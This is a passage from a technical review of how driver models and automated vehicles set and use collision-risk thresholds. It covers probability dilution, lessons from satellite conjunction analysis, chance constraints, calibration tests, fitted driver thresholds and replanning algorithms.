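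The through-lane driver notices even later, because the model multiplies the collision probability by the lane weight. When the merging car has just begun to turn, its weight in the through lane two seconds ahead is 0.67. Even on an exact collision course, the through-lane driver then perceives a risk of about 0.5, below their average threshold of 0.65. On these assumptions, the merging car must move about 0.75 metres sideways before the through-lane driver's perceived risk can reach the threshold. This may be one reason the through-lane car held its speed in more than 700 of the 900 simulations that Siebinga and colleagues ran.

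### Remedies from satellite tracking

Satellite operators have argued about dilution since the early 2000s because it affects them far more than it affects autonomous vehicles. Satellites are a few metres across, but the uncertainty in their predicted positions is usually hundreds of metres. If that uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of two satellites, the calculated collision probability cannot exceed 0.5%, even when they are about to collide head-on.

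Satellite operators use very low thresholds to compensate for the way large uncertainty lowers the calculated collision probability. NASA's conjunction team treated a probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91% of real head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined radius, and 65% when it is twenty times. Beyond about 34 times it would catch none, because no measurement can produce a probability that high. The rate of missed collisions at a given threshold therefore depends on the quality of the data, which is the strongest reason not to rely on lowering the threshold.

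They trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one. Poor data that lower the first therefore raise the second, producing confidence in safety when they should not support confidence either way. Their false confidence theorem generalises this. For any unknown but fixed quantity, there is a region around the true value so small that nearly any calculation assigns a high probability to the value lying outside it, which leaves the analyst confident in a false statement. The theorem guarantees that such regions exist, but whether the collision range is one of them depends on how wide the belief is, and at two seconds in the highway model it is not.

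They propose instead drawing a region around each satellite's predicted position that is very likely to contain the satellite, and manoeuvring whenever the two regions come close enough to allow a collision. Greater uncertainty enlarges the regions, so it always leads to more caution. They calculate that regions four standard deviations in radius keep the collision rate below 0.23%, provided the errors are Gaussian and unbiased.

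Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, use a significance test instead. They assume that the satellites will collide and calculate how surprising the tracking data would then be. The operator dismisses the encounter only if the data would be very surprising. They illustrate why this is needed with 10,000 simulated predictions of an encounter whose true miss distance was zero. About 2% of the predictions gave a collision probability below the common cut-off of one in 10,000, so an operator who read that cut-off as the chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

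In a one-dimensional version of the test, the car expected 10 metres away would have to be 5.5 metres nearer than forecast to touch. The probability of a forecast error at least that large, in either direction, is 0.03 when the standard deviation is 2.5 metres, 0.41 at 6.7 metres and 0.78 at 20 metres. It keeps rising at the larger standard deviations, where the collision probability fell. A value of 0.78 means that the forecast is too vague to rule out a crash, not that there is a 78% chance of one.

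That caution is impractical for a merging car. Four seconds ahead, the highway model's narrower Gaussian has a standard deviation of 8 metres. A rule that reacted whenever a collision lay within two standard deviations would reject any plan that came within about 20 metres of the other car's expected position, centre to centre. In dense traffic every plan comes that close, so the car would freeze. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback in orbit, where hundreds of false alarms a year use up fuel and working time.

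Satellite specialists have not reached a consensus either. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*, argue that dilution and false confidence are separate problems, and propose a distribution that can assign positive confidence to a miss distance of exactly zero. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to manoeuvre. Two of them later complained, in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024), that many proposed alternatives to the collision probability present theory without addressing the practical questions of adoption.

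Engineers have an easier option with cars than with satellites, because they can correct the width of the belief against recorded traffic. A significance test might still be useful as a second check, to tell a low risk based on good information from one based on almost none. A low risk justifies carrying on when the information is good, but when there is almost none, it is a reason to leave room for a later change of plan.

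### Combining moments and vehicles

The formula gives one probability per belief point. To assess the plan as a whole, the CEI models take the maximum of these probabilities. Comparing this maximum with a threshold is equivalent to applying the threshold at each moment separately, as many chance-constrained planners do.

A joint limit instead restricts the probability of colliding at any time during the manoeuvre. This is closer to what a passenger cares about, but it is harder to compute because collisions at neighbouring moments are not independent. If the other car overlaps the planned position at 3.0 seconds, it probably still does at 3.25. The joint probability lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of them all. For sixteen belief points, each with a 4% collision probability, the range is 4% to 64%.

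Treating the moments as independent makes the total risk depend on the time step. A plan with 350 belief points, each with a risk of 0.1%, would have a total risk of about 30%, and halving the time step would raise it further even though nothing on the road had changed. The maximum risk at any one moment has the practical advantage that it hardly depends on the time step, but it can't distinguish one risky moment from a long series of them.

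Unlike either of these measures, conditional value at risk takes account of how bad the collision would be. It is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, and the engineer chooses the percentage and how to measure loss. The controller by Wang and colleagues described earlier uses this measure to limit risk.

The three measures can each prefer a different plan. Imagine 100 equally likely futures for the other driver, and take impact speed as the loss:

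| Plan | Futures that end in a collision | Impact speed | Highest risk at any moment | Joint probability | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze in ahead | 6, all at the same moment | 2 m/s | 6% | 6% | 2 m/s |
| Drive alongside, then merge | 20, four at each of five moments | 5 m/s | 4% | 20% | 5 m/s |
| Cut across late | 5, all at the same moment | 15 m/s | 5% | 5% | 15 m/s |

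The maximum is lowest for driving alongside, even though that plan has the highest chance of a crash. The joint probability is lowest for cutting across late, which has the most violent crash. Conditional value at risk is lowest for squeezing in ahead, and would still be lowest if that plan caused a 2 m/s bump in all 100 futures. An engineer who cares about both the frequency and severity of crashes therefore needs more than one limit.

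Börve and colleagues compared several of these choices in simulation, each with a 5% limit. Two articulated lorries approach an unregulated crossing at 20 km/h, each 15 metres away, and the human driver is initially equally likely to brake or drive on. The planner knows the true probabilities and fixes its responses in advance. They counted any approach closer than 0.6 metres as a collision and ran 10,000 simulations of each design.

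| Where the 5% limit applies | Automated lorry crossed first | Collisions | Average number of time steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each time step | 50.0% | 4.94% | 0.162 |
| Whole manoeuvre | 47.6% | 1.72% | 0.050 |
| After each decision by the other driver | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With seven time steps, a 5% limit at each step could have allowed collisions in up to 35% of runs. The actual rate was 4.94%, because the violations fell mostly in the same runs. When the 5% limit applied to the whole manoeuvre, collisions occurred in far fewer than 5% of runs. This is because the planner, to keep the problem solvable, limits the expected number of violations rather than the probability of having any. Each run with a violation had about three, so the planner counted the same collision about three times.

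The third design weighs each decision of the other driver without accounting for how unlikely the preceding decisions were. It therefore gives improbable chains of events as much weight as probable ones, and the lorry never went first. The joint limit lowered the rate of successful crossings by about two percentage points and cut collisions by two thirds, which looks like a good trade-off.

With several vehicles nearby, the controller must also combine the risks they pose. The usual formula assumes the risks are independent and gives $1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ for two vehicles. Two cars that each pose a risk of 0.3 then pose a combined risk of 0.51, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 even though neither car's risk does. Drivers in a queue react to one another, so independence is again only an approximation. The published CEI simulations don't need to combine risks across vehicles because each contains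 only two cars.

### What a collision probability leaves out

In the 2023 model, speed and acceleration do not add to the perceived risk, so a touch of bumpers at walking pace counts the same as a crash at highway speed. In one of the 2023 simulations, the driver with the lower risk thresholds, supposedly the more cautious one, accelerated hard and reached the merge point first, because high speed lowered the collision probability without adding to the perceived risk. Siebinga and colleagues point out that many people would regard such speeds as risky in themselves.

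The 2025 highway model still does not include severity, but Siebinga and colleagues had to add two other terms to account for steering. Both range from 0 to 1, like the collision risk, and the driver keeps each of the three separately below the same threshold.

The road-boundary term is close to 0 inside the lanes and rises steeply to 1 outside them. It rises more gently in the merge lane, to help the optimiser find a path into the through lane. It also depends on how far along the merge lane the car is, with a transition centred 25 metres before the end. Since the term depends only on the car's own plan, which the model treats as certain, uncertainty does not dilute it. A merging driver can therefore react to the end of the ramp up to seven seconds ahead, but to a collision only two or three seconds ahead.

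The lane-crossing term discourages driving between two lanes. It is high when the car is away from a lane centre and pointing straight down the road, and low when the car is at an angle, as it would be during a lane change. According to the published formula, in a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car pointing straight ahead exceeds a risk of 0.625 once it is about 0.3 metres off centre. A car on the line between the lanes stays below that level only if it is angled at least 1.8 degrees from the direction of the road. A slow, shallow lane change could therefore count as risky even with no other cars nearby.

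The collision term also depends on the car's sideways position. The model multiplies the overlap probability by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as the side of the car approaches the lane boundary, and equals one half when the side is 25 centimetres short of it.

These additions make the model steer sensibly, but they also change what its risk threshold means. The collision risk is meant to be a probability, but the lane-crossing risk comes from a curve that the researchers shaped by hand, so a value of 0.6 doesn't correspond to the frequency of any event.

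### Checking the stated risk against real collisions

Calibration is harder to check for collision risks than for lane-change forecasts, because a working controller changes the vehicle's plan to prevent the predicted collision. A low collision rate therefore does not show that the computed risks were accurate.

One solution is to fix the plan and let the simulation run to the end, as in the lorry experiment. The collision rate in that experiment came within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit at each step, but only because the planner knew the other driver's true probabilities. In a second experiment, Börve and colleagues had the planner learn those probabilities from data and replan continuously during a highway lane change. None of the 100 simulations of each design ended in a collision. This is encouraging about the manoeuvre's safety but provides little evidence that the learned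 probabilities were accurate. Börve and colleagues note that learning them from data removes the theoretical guarantee.

The other solution is to test only the next instant, which the controller has little time left to change. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) does this with a small simulated robot among simulated pedestrians. Twenty times a second, the robot's controller samples 400 sequences of commands, estimates the collision probability along each, and averages the sequences, giving the better ones more weight. The robot drives 36 metres along a corridor with one of three levels of crowding.

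The experiment deliberately distorted two inputs, the pedestrian forecasts and the robot's estimate of its own position. An overconfident input reports less uncertainty than there really is, and an underconfident one reports more. The study then compared the predicted risk for the next twentieth of a second with whether the robot was in fact within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian, which counted as a collision. There were at least 100 runs of each combination. The results for the most crowded corridor were:

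| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's own position | Average predicted risk | Time in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

The predicted risk was lower than the observed rate in all twelve combinations of crowding and distortion, by a factor of about 2 to 130. Even exaggerating the uncertainty in both inputs did not raise the prediction to the observed rate.

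Serfling and colleagues attribute the last row to dilution. Exaggerating both uncertainties halved the predicted risk compared with exaggerating only the pedestrsians' uncertainty, and the robot drove faster and failed more often. The fall in predicted risk fits this explanation well. The extra failures are harder to interpret, because exaggerating the position uncertainty also cut the success rate from 88% to 47% when the pedestrian forecasts were overconfident. The experiment exaggerated the position uncertainty by changing the positioning software's noise settings, which may have made the position estimates themselves worse. The paper also gives the risk limit as 5% in one equation and 95% in another. If the controller used 95%, the limit would almost never have rejected a plan.

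Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so the study also scored each prediction using the Brier score, the mean of $(p - c)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $c$ is 1 if a collision occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. When collisions are rare, even a constant low forecast scores well, so a useful baseline is to always predict the average collision rate. In the first row of the table, this baseline would score 0.046 and the robot scored 0.047, so the robot's moment-by-moment predictions were slightly worse than a constant prediction. In the third row, the robot did better than the baseline, scoring 0.035 against 0.039.

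The logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily and separates the two settings more clearly, at 1.04 against 0.13. A collision that the controller had given a probability of one in 1,000 adds ten times as much to this loss as one it had given a probability of one in two.

An error factor measured in a pedestrian corridor does not carry over to a highway merge. The same method could be used there, but nobody appears to have applied it to a CEI model. Such a test would have to use individual belief points, because the maximum over the whole plan is not the probability of any single event and so cannot be compared with a collision frequency. Researchers could take recorded merges, compute the belief at each moment, and count how often the other car was later within the bounds of collision of a hypothetical plan. Because the recorded driver was not reacting to that plan, the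 test would check the forecast and the overlap formula but not the driver's response.

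## Setting the risk threshold, from conservative to aggressive driving

A lower risk threshold makes a car leave more room. For a belief with a single Gaussian, the collision formula gives the approximate amount.

Suppose the other car is behind, and the controller expects a gap of $g$ metres between the bumpers at some future moment. The centres are then $g+L$ apart, and the collision probability is

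$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{g+2L}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is close to 1 as long as the belief is narrow compared with two car lengths. Replacing it with 1 and setting $p_c$ equal to the threshold $\rho$ gives

$$g \approx \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

The factor $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ is a normal quantile, the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share $\rho$ of a normal distribution lies. The table uses a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, the 2023 model's value four seconds ahead after one speed reading. The last column replaces the single Gaussian with an equally weighted mixture of two Gaussians, like the 2024 model's, in which the second has three times the variance of the first.

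| Risk threshold | Expected gap, one Gaussian | Expected gap, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.35 | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.05 | 4.1 m | 5.8 m |
| 0.01 | 5.8 m | 8.9 m |
| 0.000001 | 11.9 m | 20 m |

The shape of the belief hardly matters when the risk threshold is near 0.5, but it changes the result by 8 metres when the threshold is one in a million. With a strict threshold, the result therefore depends on the far tail of the belief, and recorded traffic contains very few of the events needed to check that tail.

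The gap is also proportional to the spread of the belief. A threshold of 0.05 gives about 4 metres here, but about 13 metres with the 8-metre standard deviation of the narrower Gaussian in the 2025 model. A threshold taken from one model therefore means little in another unless the belief is carried over too. The approximation is inaccurate for very wide beliefs, because probability dilution limits how high the risk can go.

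### Why a threshold near 0.5 cannot be a safety target

By this formula, a CEI driver with the default upper threshold of 0.5 will continue with a plan with an expected gap of zero. At 0.6, the driver tolerates an expected overlap of 0.6 metres. The simulated cars still avoid most collisions because crossing the upper threshold starts a correction, and the corrected plan has to meet a stricter limit. In the 2023 model, that limit is the average of the upper and lower thresholds, which is 0.35 by default and corresponds to an expected gap of about a metre.

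A chance constraint instead limits the probability of failure in the plan that the car is about to follow, after the planner has already searched for a better one. Engineers therefore set low limits, such as the 5% limit in the lorry simulations by Börve and colleagues.

Even 5% is far too high for an acceptable crash rate. Bernhard (2022), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that a collision probability can serve as a safety measure only if the planner can resolve values near the rate of fatal events, about one per million hours of driving. Human drivers are close to that rate. Kolekar (2021), in *Driver's risk field*, cites 0.68 deaths per 100 million kilometres in the US, or about 0.7 per million hours at 100 km/h.

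Bernhard considers such a limit infeasible to enforce while driving. A planner that estimates risk by sampling other drivers' possible behaviour would need about a million samples for a one-in-a-million event to appear once. A formula avoids the sampling, but its result depends on the assumed tail of the distribution, and different assumptions lead to the 8-metre disagreement in the table.

A risk limit also needs to specify the period it covers. A 1% limit applied separately to each merge would allow a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 independent merges. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) instead states the permitted risk as a function of the interval's length. The planner distributes this allowance over time, so it can accept more risk when that helps and less at other times. The researchers tested the algorithm in driving simulations, including one with a realistically low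 limit, and demonstrated it on a heavy autonomous truck.

Other researchers object to applying the same caution everywhere. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) criticises probabilistic limits for treating danger as possible at any point in the plan. Its planner instead assumes hostile behaviour from other drivers during a chosen part of the plan, when such behaviour is most likely. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) makes a related complaint about safety filters, which check a learned driving policy's decisions. These filters usually apply fixed conservative limits regardless of how reliable each decision is, which may make the car less adaptable in close interactions.

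I would not read any of this as an argument for abandoning the CEI threshold in a vehicle.

A car could use a high risk threshold to decide when to reconsider its plan and a separate, much lower limit to decide which plans it may follow.

### High and low thresholds in simulation

Siebinga and colleagues tested the effect of the thresholds in two 2023 simulations, scenarios C and D. In both, the two cars start level with each other at 10 metres per second and both drivers want to hold that speed, so the drivers differ only in their thresholds.

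| | Left driver's lower and upper thresholds | Right driver's lower and upper thresholds | Who went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario C | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | Right |
| Scenario D | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | Left |

As expected, the left driver in Scenario C reached its upper threshold first and braked. The right driver held speed for longer, braked briefly, then accelerated into the space the left driver had made. Because it tolerated more risk, the right driver went first and strayed less from the desired speed, which looks like aggressive driving.

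In scenario D, changing the left driver's lower threshold by 0.1 reversed the order in which the drivers went. The change raised the limit on the left driver's new plans from 0.30 to 0.35, while the upper threshold stayed at 0.4. After each correction, the perceived risk could therefore rise by only 0.05 before triggering another, half as much as in scenario C. The left driver replanned more often, and one search for a new plan initially failed. The model then tried other strategies and switched from braking to accelerating. The supposedly cautious driver went first and departed further from the desired speed than the aggressive one.

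Each scenario is a single run of a model with no randomness, so neither shows how often such reversals happen. Siebinga and colleagues add that a different numerical solver could also change who goes first when the cars are this evenly matched. In such near ties, a small adjustment to a vehicle's risk threshold can change its behaviour a lot.

A low threshold also does not guarantee gentle driving if the risk measure ignores speed and acceleration. The planner penalises hard acceleration and departures from the desired speed, but only when choosing among plans that satisfy the risk limit. A stricter limit can therefore require a larger manoeuvre. An engineer could include speed and acceleration in the risk measure, or cap acceleration directly, though a cap would remove some escape routes.

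### Fitting thresholds to 18 drivers

For the 2024 model, Siebinga and colleagues estimated thresholds for the 18 people who had driven in pairs in their simulator. They first simulated one CEI driver approaching a car that kept a constant speed, using 625 combinations of upper and lower threshold in each of 11 starting conditions. They recorded how much the simulated driver's speed changed after one second. Then, for each of a participant's 110 trials, they found the combination that best reproduced the participant's speed change after one second.

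This gave 1,980 pairs of thresholds. A regression separated them into a base value for each person and adjustments that apply to everyone. The upper base values average about 0.55 and range from 0.488 to 0.736, with all but one below 0.64. The lower base values range from 0.058 to 0.320.

The differences within pairs match how the drivers behaved. In pair 3, the left driver, with an upper value of 0.488, did more to avoid a collision, while the right driver, at 0.631, barely changed speed. When both drivers in a pair contributed about equally, their values were similar.

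The fit is hard because each trial gives little information about the upper threshold. The driver acts if the perceived risk exceeds this threshold and does nothing otherwise, so a trial shows only whether the risk exceeded it. The strength of the reaction adds no information about it, because in the 2024 model the lower threshold sets the limit for the new plan. The model predicts the same immediate reaction for every upper threshold below the risk at the start of the trial, and no reaction for every one above the highest risk in the first second. Siebinga and colleagues call their grid search inefficient and imprecise, and expect it to be difficult to use once steering is involved.

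The fit used only the first second of each trial, before the drivers had much chance to influence each other. The model later agreed with the drivers on outcomes such as who merged first, which is therefore real evidence for it. However, the test involved the same people and starting conditions, and the researchers had tuned the noise settings by hand to reflect the same data.

The fitted values do not measure how much danger people accept on the road, because they depend on the assumed belief. A wider or narrower belief would give different perceived risks for the same behaviour. The participants also could not be hurt, and the penalty for a collision was a 20-second pause. The model using their thresholds collided in 29 of 990 trials, which closely matches the participants' 28 of 990, but that collision rate would be far too high for a real vehicle.

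### Who is expected to act

Two drivers can perceive the same risk while custom expects one of them to deal with it. On an ordinary road, the driver behind usually has to avoid hitting the car in front. The 2024 model represents this with incentive functions, which adjust each driver's thresholds according to the two cars' relative position and speed. For the upper threshold, the fitted function is

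$$\rho_u = \theta_u + 0.003\,\Delta p + 0.018\,\Delta v - 0.006\,\Delta p\,\Delta v,$$

where $\theta_u$ is the driver's base value, $\Delta p$ is how many metres ahead the driver is, and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the driver is going, in metres per second.

When two drivers travel at equal speeds and one is 4 metres ahead, the leading driver's risk threshold is 0.012 above the base value and the other's is 0.012 below it, so the driver behind will tend to act first. If the driver behind is also 0.8 metres per second slower, their threshold falls to 0.046 below the base value. The difference of 0.024 at equal speeds is small compared with the range of about 0.25 between the most and least tolerant participants, so personality can easily outweigh position in this model.

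One limitation of the function is that it is the same for every driver. In pair 6, whichever driver was at a disadvantage tended to do more. The simulated pair showed this less clearly because the function was fitted to all the pairs, and others did not behave that way. The experiment also gave neither driver the right of way, so the function cannot represent that rule.

In the highway model, Siebinga and colleagues gave the merging driver a slightly lower average threshold than the through-lane driver, 0.625 against 0.65, because the merging driver has more responsibility for resolving the conflict. Individual thresholds varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the merging driver had the higher threshold in about 4% of pairs.

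Across the 900 simulations, merging drivers with higher thresholds were more likely to go first. The regression coefficient of 22.9 (p = 0.01) means raising the threshold by 0.01 multiplied their odds of going first by about 1.26, enough to raise an even chance to 56%. For the through-lane driver, the coefficient was 8.6 (p = 0.2), which is not statistically significant.

The simulations do not show that only the merging driver's tolerance matters, or even that it has a larger effect than the through-lane driver's. The two coefficients differ by about 14, with a standard error of about 11 estimated from the p-values. The thresholds also varied very little, and the through-lane driver in this model notices conflicts late and usually holds speed. A through-lane driver with a much lower threshold might well change the outcome.

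### Limits based on braking distance

An engineer can also base the threshold on what the car can physically do. In *Navigating Congested Environments with Risk Level Sets*, Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) assign risk values to the space around every other vehicle. The value is highest at the vehicle and falls with distance, more slowly in the vehicle's direction of travel. The planner adds up these values and keeps the car within a "risk level set", the area where the total is below the threshold.

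The cost is not a probability, so its absolute value means little. Its upper limit comes from the braking distance $R_b$. For two vehicles, the maximum threshold is

$$H_T = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-R_b^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the cost falls with distance. Staying below $H_T$ is meant to leave enough room to stop. A conservative driver uses half of $H_T$ and an aggressive one uses 90% of it. If the braking distance and $\sigma$ are both 20 metres, and the vehicles have no relative speed, the conservative driver stays about 26 metres away and the aggressive one about 21. Aggression here means giving up spare room beyond the braking distance.

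Pierson and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 40 metres per second on 2 kilometres of a four-lane highway, among cars travelling at 17 to 29 metres per second. They ran 100 trials of each combination.

| Other cars | Travel time, conservative | Travel time, aggressive | Lane changes, conservative | Lane changes, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.7 s | 56.9 s | 9.7 | 13.4 |
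| 150 | 68.1 s | 63.4 s | 8.4 | 14.2 |
| 200 | 69.2 s | 67.2 s | 7.0 | 12.8 |

The aggressive setting saved the least time in the heaviest traffic, where other drivers also had to accommodate it most. It saved 2 seconds there with 5.8 extra lane changes, compared with 5.8 seconds and 3.7 extra lane changes in the lightest traffic.

The guarantee against collisions assumes that all other drivers avoid collisions when they can and always have room to stop. A distracted driver, or one following too closely, violates that assumption. The method also lacks an equivalent of the CEI belief about a particular driver's intentions, so it cannot relax its limit for someone who is evidently yielding.

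### Risk as probability times consequence

The idea of a risk threshold is much older than the CEI framework. In 1976, Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers correct their course only when perceived risk exceeds a personal limit. They defined risk as the subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence, whereas the CEI models use only the probability.

*Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) turned the theory into a working model. In this model, the driver's risk field represents where drivers believe their own car might be over the next 3.5 seconds. The field is strongest near the car, lengthens with speed and widens with steering. The model multiplies the field by a map of how bad it would be to hit each place, then adds up the result. Unlike a CEI model, it represents uncertainty about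 the driver's own car rather than the other car.

The field's shape came from an earlier simulator experiment described in Kolekar's thesis. Eight participants each encountered 308 identical obstacles at 77 positions ahead of the car. Because hitting any of them had the same consequence, the researchers could interpret differences in how strongly people reacted as differences in perceived probability. All the participants reacted even to obstacles outside the width of the car.

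Kolekar and colleagues fitted the driver model to one volunteer, who drove a virtual track ten times normally and ten times faster. The risk threshold rose from 3,000 for normal driving to 5,200 for the sporty style. These numbers have meaning only on the chosen scale, which assigns 500 to leaving the lane and 2,500 to hitting a car. With the sporty settings, the model took curves faster and followed other cars more closely. The higher threshold does not explain all of this change, because the sporty settings also raised the desired speed from 21.6 to 26 metres per second and roughly doubled how strongly the model accelerated towards it.

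The field lengthens with speed, so driving faster near an obstacle raises the perceived risk. This gives a cautious driver in the model a reason to slow down, which the left driver in scenario D lacked. But the model treats other vehicles' future movements as known, so it could not replace a CEI belief in a contested merge.

After overtaking, the simulated car moved back only far enough to bring the risk below the threshold and did not fully return to its lane, a fault typical of threshold rules. The lower threshold in the CEI models addresses the same problem.

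### Limiting the time spent too close

Bernhard's planner limits the share of driving time during which the car may violate a safety envelope, rather than using collision probabilities. One such envelope is the distance the car would need to stop if the car ahead braked. A limit of 10%, for example, would allow six minutes of violations in an hour.

Bernhard got the idea from human drivers, who often follow more closely than the strict safe distance in dense traffic. A more conservative limit is not always safer, because a car that always keeps the strict safe distance may brake abruptly to restore it and surprise the drivers around it. In one of his examples, an automated car turning left brakes hard because the car ahead has slowed, and an oncoming driver who did not expect it to stop hits it. He also cites studies in which automated cars were disproportionately often hit from behind in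 minor accidents.

Envelope violations are common enough that a planner can estimate their rate from a manageable number of samples, and an engineer can check it afterwards. If the car was allowed to violate the envelope 10% of the time but did so 20% of the time, the predictions were wrong. A limit of one collision per million hours can't be checked as quickly. Bernhard tested the approach in simulation and intended it for dense traffic below 50 km/h, where crashes are less severe.

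The share of time spent inside the safe distance is a weak measure of actual harm. Six minutes slightly inside that distance count the same as six minutes almost touching the car ahead, unless the engineer defines several envelopes. Engineers also cannot convert the permitted share into a number of crashes without data on how often violations lead to crashes.

### Whose risk counts

All these limits apply to the risk perceived by the car or driver making the plan. The same manoeuvre may pose a greater risk to someone else. A cyclist is more vulnerable in a collision than the people in the car, and a driver who has not seen a car in their blind spot cannot prepare for it to cut in.

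Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compared three ways for an automated car to account for this. An egoistic planner counts only the risk (expected collision severity) to the car itself, an altruistic one only the risk to other road users, and a collective one the average of the two. The planners minimise this risk alongside other goals, such as keeping to a desired speed, so there is no risk threshold.

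In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner raised the automated car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with the egoistic planner. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it exposed the automated car to much more risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective planner did. These figures are changes in calculated risk, not in crashes, and the other vehicles did not react to the automated car.

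The collective planner could also drive assertively. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when it assumed they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these predictability levels by hand because models of how others predict an automated car are still at an early stage. A vehicle would have to estimate them, and if it overestimated its predictability, it would drive assertively towards drivers who did not expect its movements.

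An engineer could turn this into a threshold by calculating the risk to each affected person separately and requiring each risk to stay below a limit. A large reduction in one person's risk could then not offset an increase in another's, as it can in an average. Separate limits would also leave the planner with fewer acceptable plans, and possibly none in dense traffic.

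## Replanning when the risk exceeds the threshold

When the perceived risk exceeds the threshold, the CEI models use an optimiser to find a new plan. This program searches for the plan that scores best on speed and effort among those that keep collision risk within a limit.

### The replanning algorithm

The 2023 model gives a plan of $N$ steps the cost

$$c = \sum_{n=0}^{N} (v_n - v_d)^2 + a_n^2,$$

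where $v_n$ is the speed at step $n$, $v_d$ the desired speed and $a_n$ the acceleration the driver applies. The plan has 80 steps, twenty per second. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Keep the current plan while its perceived risk stays below the upper threshold, extending it at constant speed.
2. When the risk exceeds the threshold, minimise the cost again, but accept only plans whose risk is below a stricter limit. Start the search from the old plan.
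3. If that search fails, consider three other starting points: full braking, no input and full acceleration. Search again from the one with the lowest cost.
4. If there is still no plan, brake fully when behind the other car or accelerate fully when ahead, and search again at the next step. The 2024 model introduced this fallback.

The starting point matters because the optimiser improves a plan by small changes and tends to settle on a nearby solution. If the car is already braking, the optimiser will therefore try harder braking before acceleration. Siebinga and colleagues chose this approach to represent a driver's limited mental effort. In a vehicle, it would also discourage switching between going first and going second. However, a purely numerical failure in step 2 can change the car's strategy, as happened in scenario D.

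The 2023 paper does not make clear whether step 3 optimises the three candidates before comparing their costs, so anyone implementing it has to decide. Without optimisation, a car near its desired speed would almost always choose "no input", because the cost does not include risk.

The 2024 model plans a single constant acceleration for the next six seconds, so its optimiser only has to find one number. The 2025 highway model plans acceleration, braking and steering at 350 moments, so its optimiser has to find 1,050. Its cost function also penalises pointing away from the road direction, jerky steering and staying in the merge lane. Siebinga and colleagues report that designing these terms took a long time and sometimes led to failed searches, swerving or driving off the road. They suggest planning positions directly and letting a simpler controller work out the pedal and steering inputs.

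### Why the new plan needs a stricter limit

If a new plan's risk were only just below the upper threshold, the next small increase would trigger another replan. The three models leave different margins below that threshold. In the table, the 2024 row uses the 18 participants' average thresholds, before adjustment for the cars' relative position and speed.

| Model | Risk that triggers a replan | Limit on the new plan | Return to normal driving |
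|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, default | 0.50 | 0.35 (average of the two thresholds) | Risk below 0.20 and 2.0 s since the last replan; new limit 0.35 |
| 2024, average driver | 0.55 | 0.16 (0.8 × lower threshold) | Risk below 0.20 for 1.6 s; new limit 0.33 (0.6 × upper threshold) |
| 2025, average merging driver | 0.625 | 0.47 (0.75 × threshold), or 0.59 (0.95 × threshold) after a failed search | No lower threshold described |

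If two 4.5-metre cars are on an exact collision course four seconds from the merge point, braking at 0.5 m/s² would lower the risk to about 0.55, based on the 2024 belief about a steady driver (using the corrected formula). The model's typical error in perceived speed, 0.15 m/s, could then push the risk back over the threshold. Meeting the 0.16 limit requires braking at about 1 m/s², which leaves an expected gap of 3.5 metres.

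A risk limit above 0.5, like the relaxed one in the 2025 model, allows plans in which the cars are expected to overlap. As the predicted overlap gets closer and the belief narrows, the computed risk of such a plan rises, so the car will have to replan again unless the other driver makes room.

### Returning to normal speed

The lower threshold brings the car back to its normal speed once the conflict is over, and the waiting time keeps it from speeding up as soon as the risk dips.

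The two models that use a waiting time define it differently. The 2023 version measures the time since the last replan, so a brief dip in risk can be enough if the last replan was more than two seconds ago. The 2024 version requires the risk to stay below the lower threshold for the whole 1.6 seconds, which suits noisy measurements better.

In the 2024 model, an avoidance plan must have a risk below 0.8 times the lower threshold, so the waiting time can start at once. In the 2023 model, by contrast, a new plan may have a risk of 0.35, and the car cannot return to normal until later events bring the risk below 0.20. The 2024 model also replans when the car reaches its desired speed while still accelerating or braking, so that the car does not overshoot that speed.

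### Replanning at every step instead

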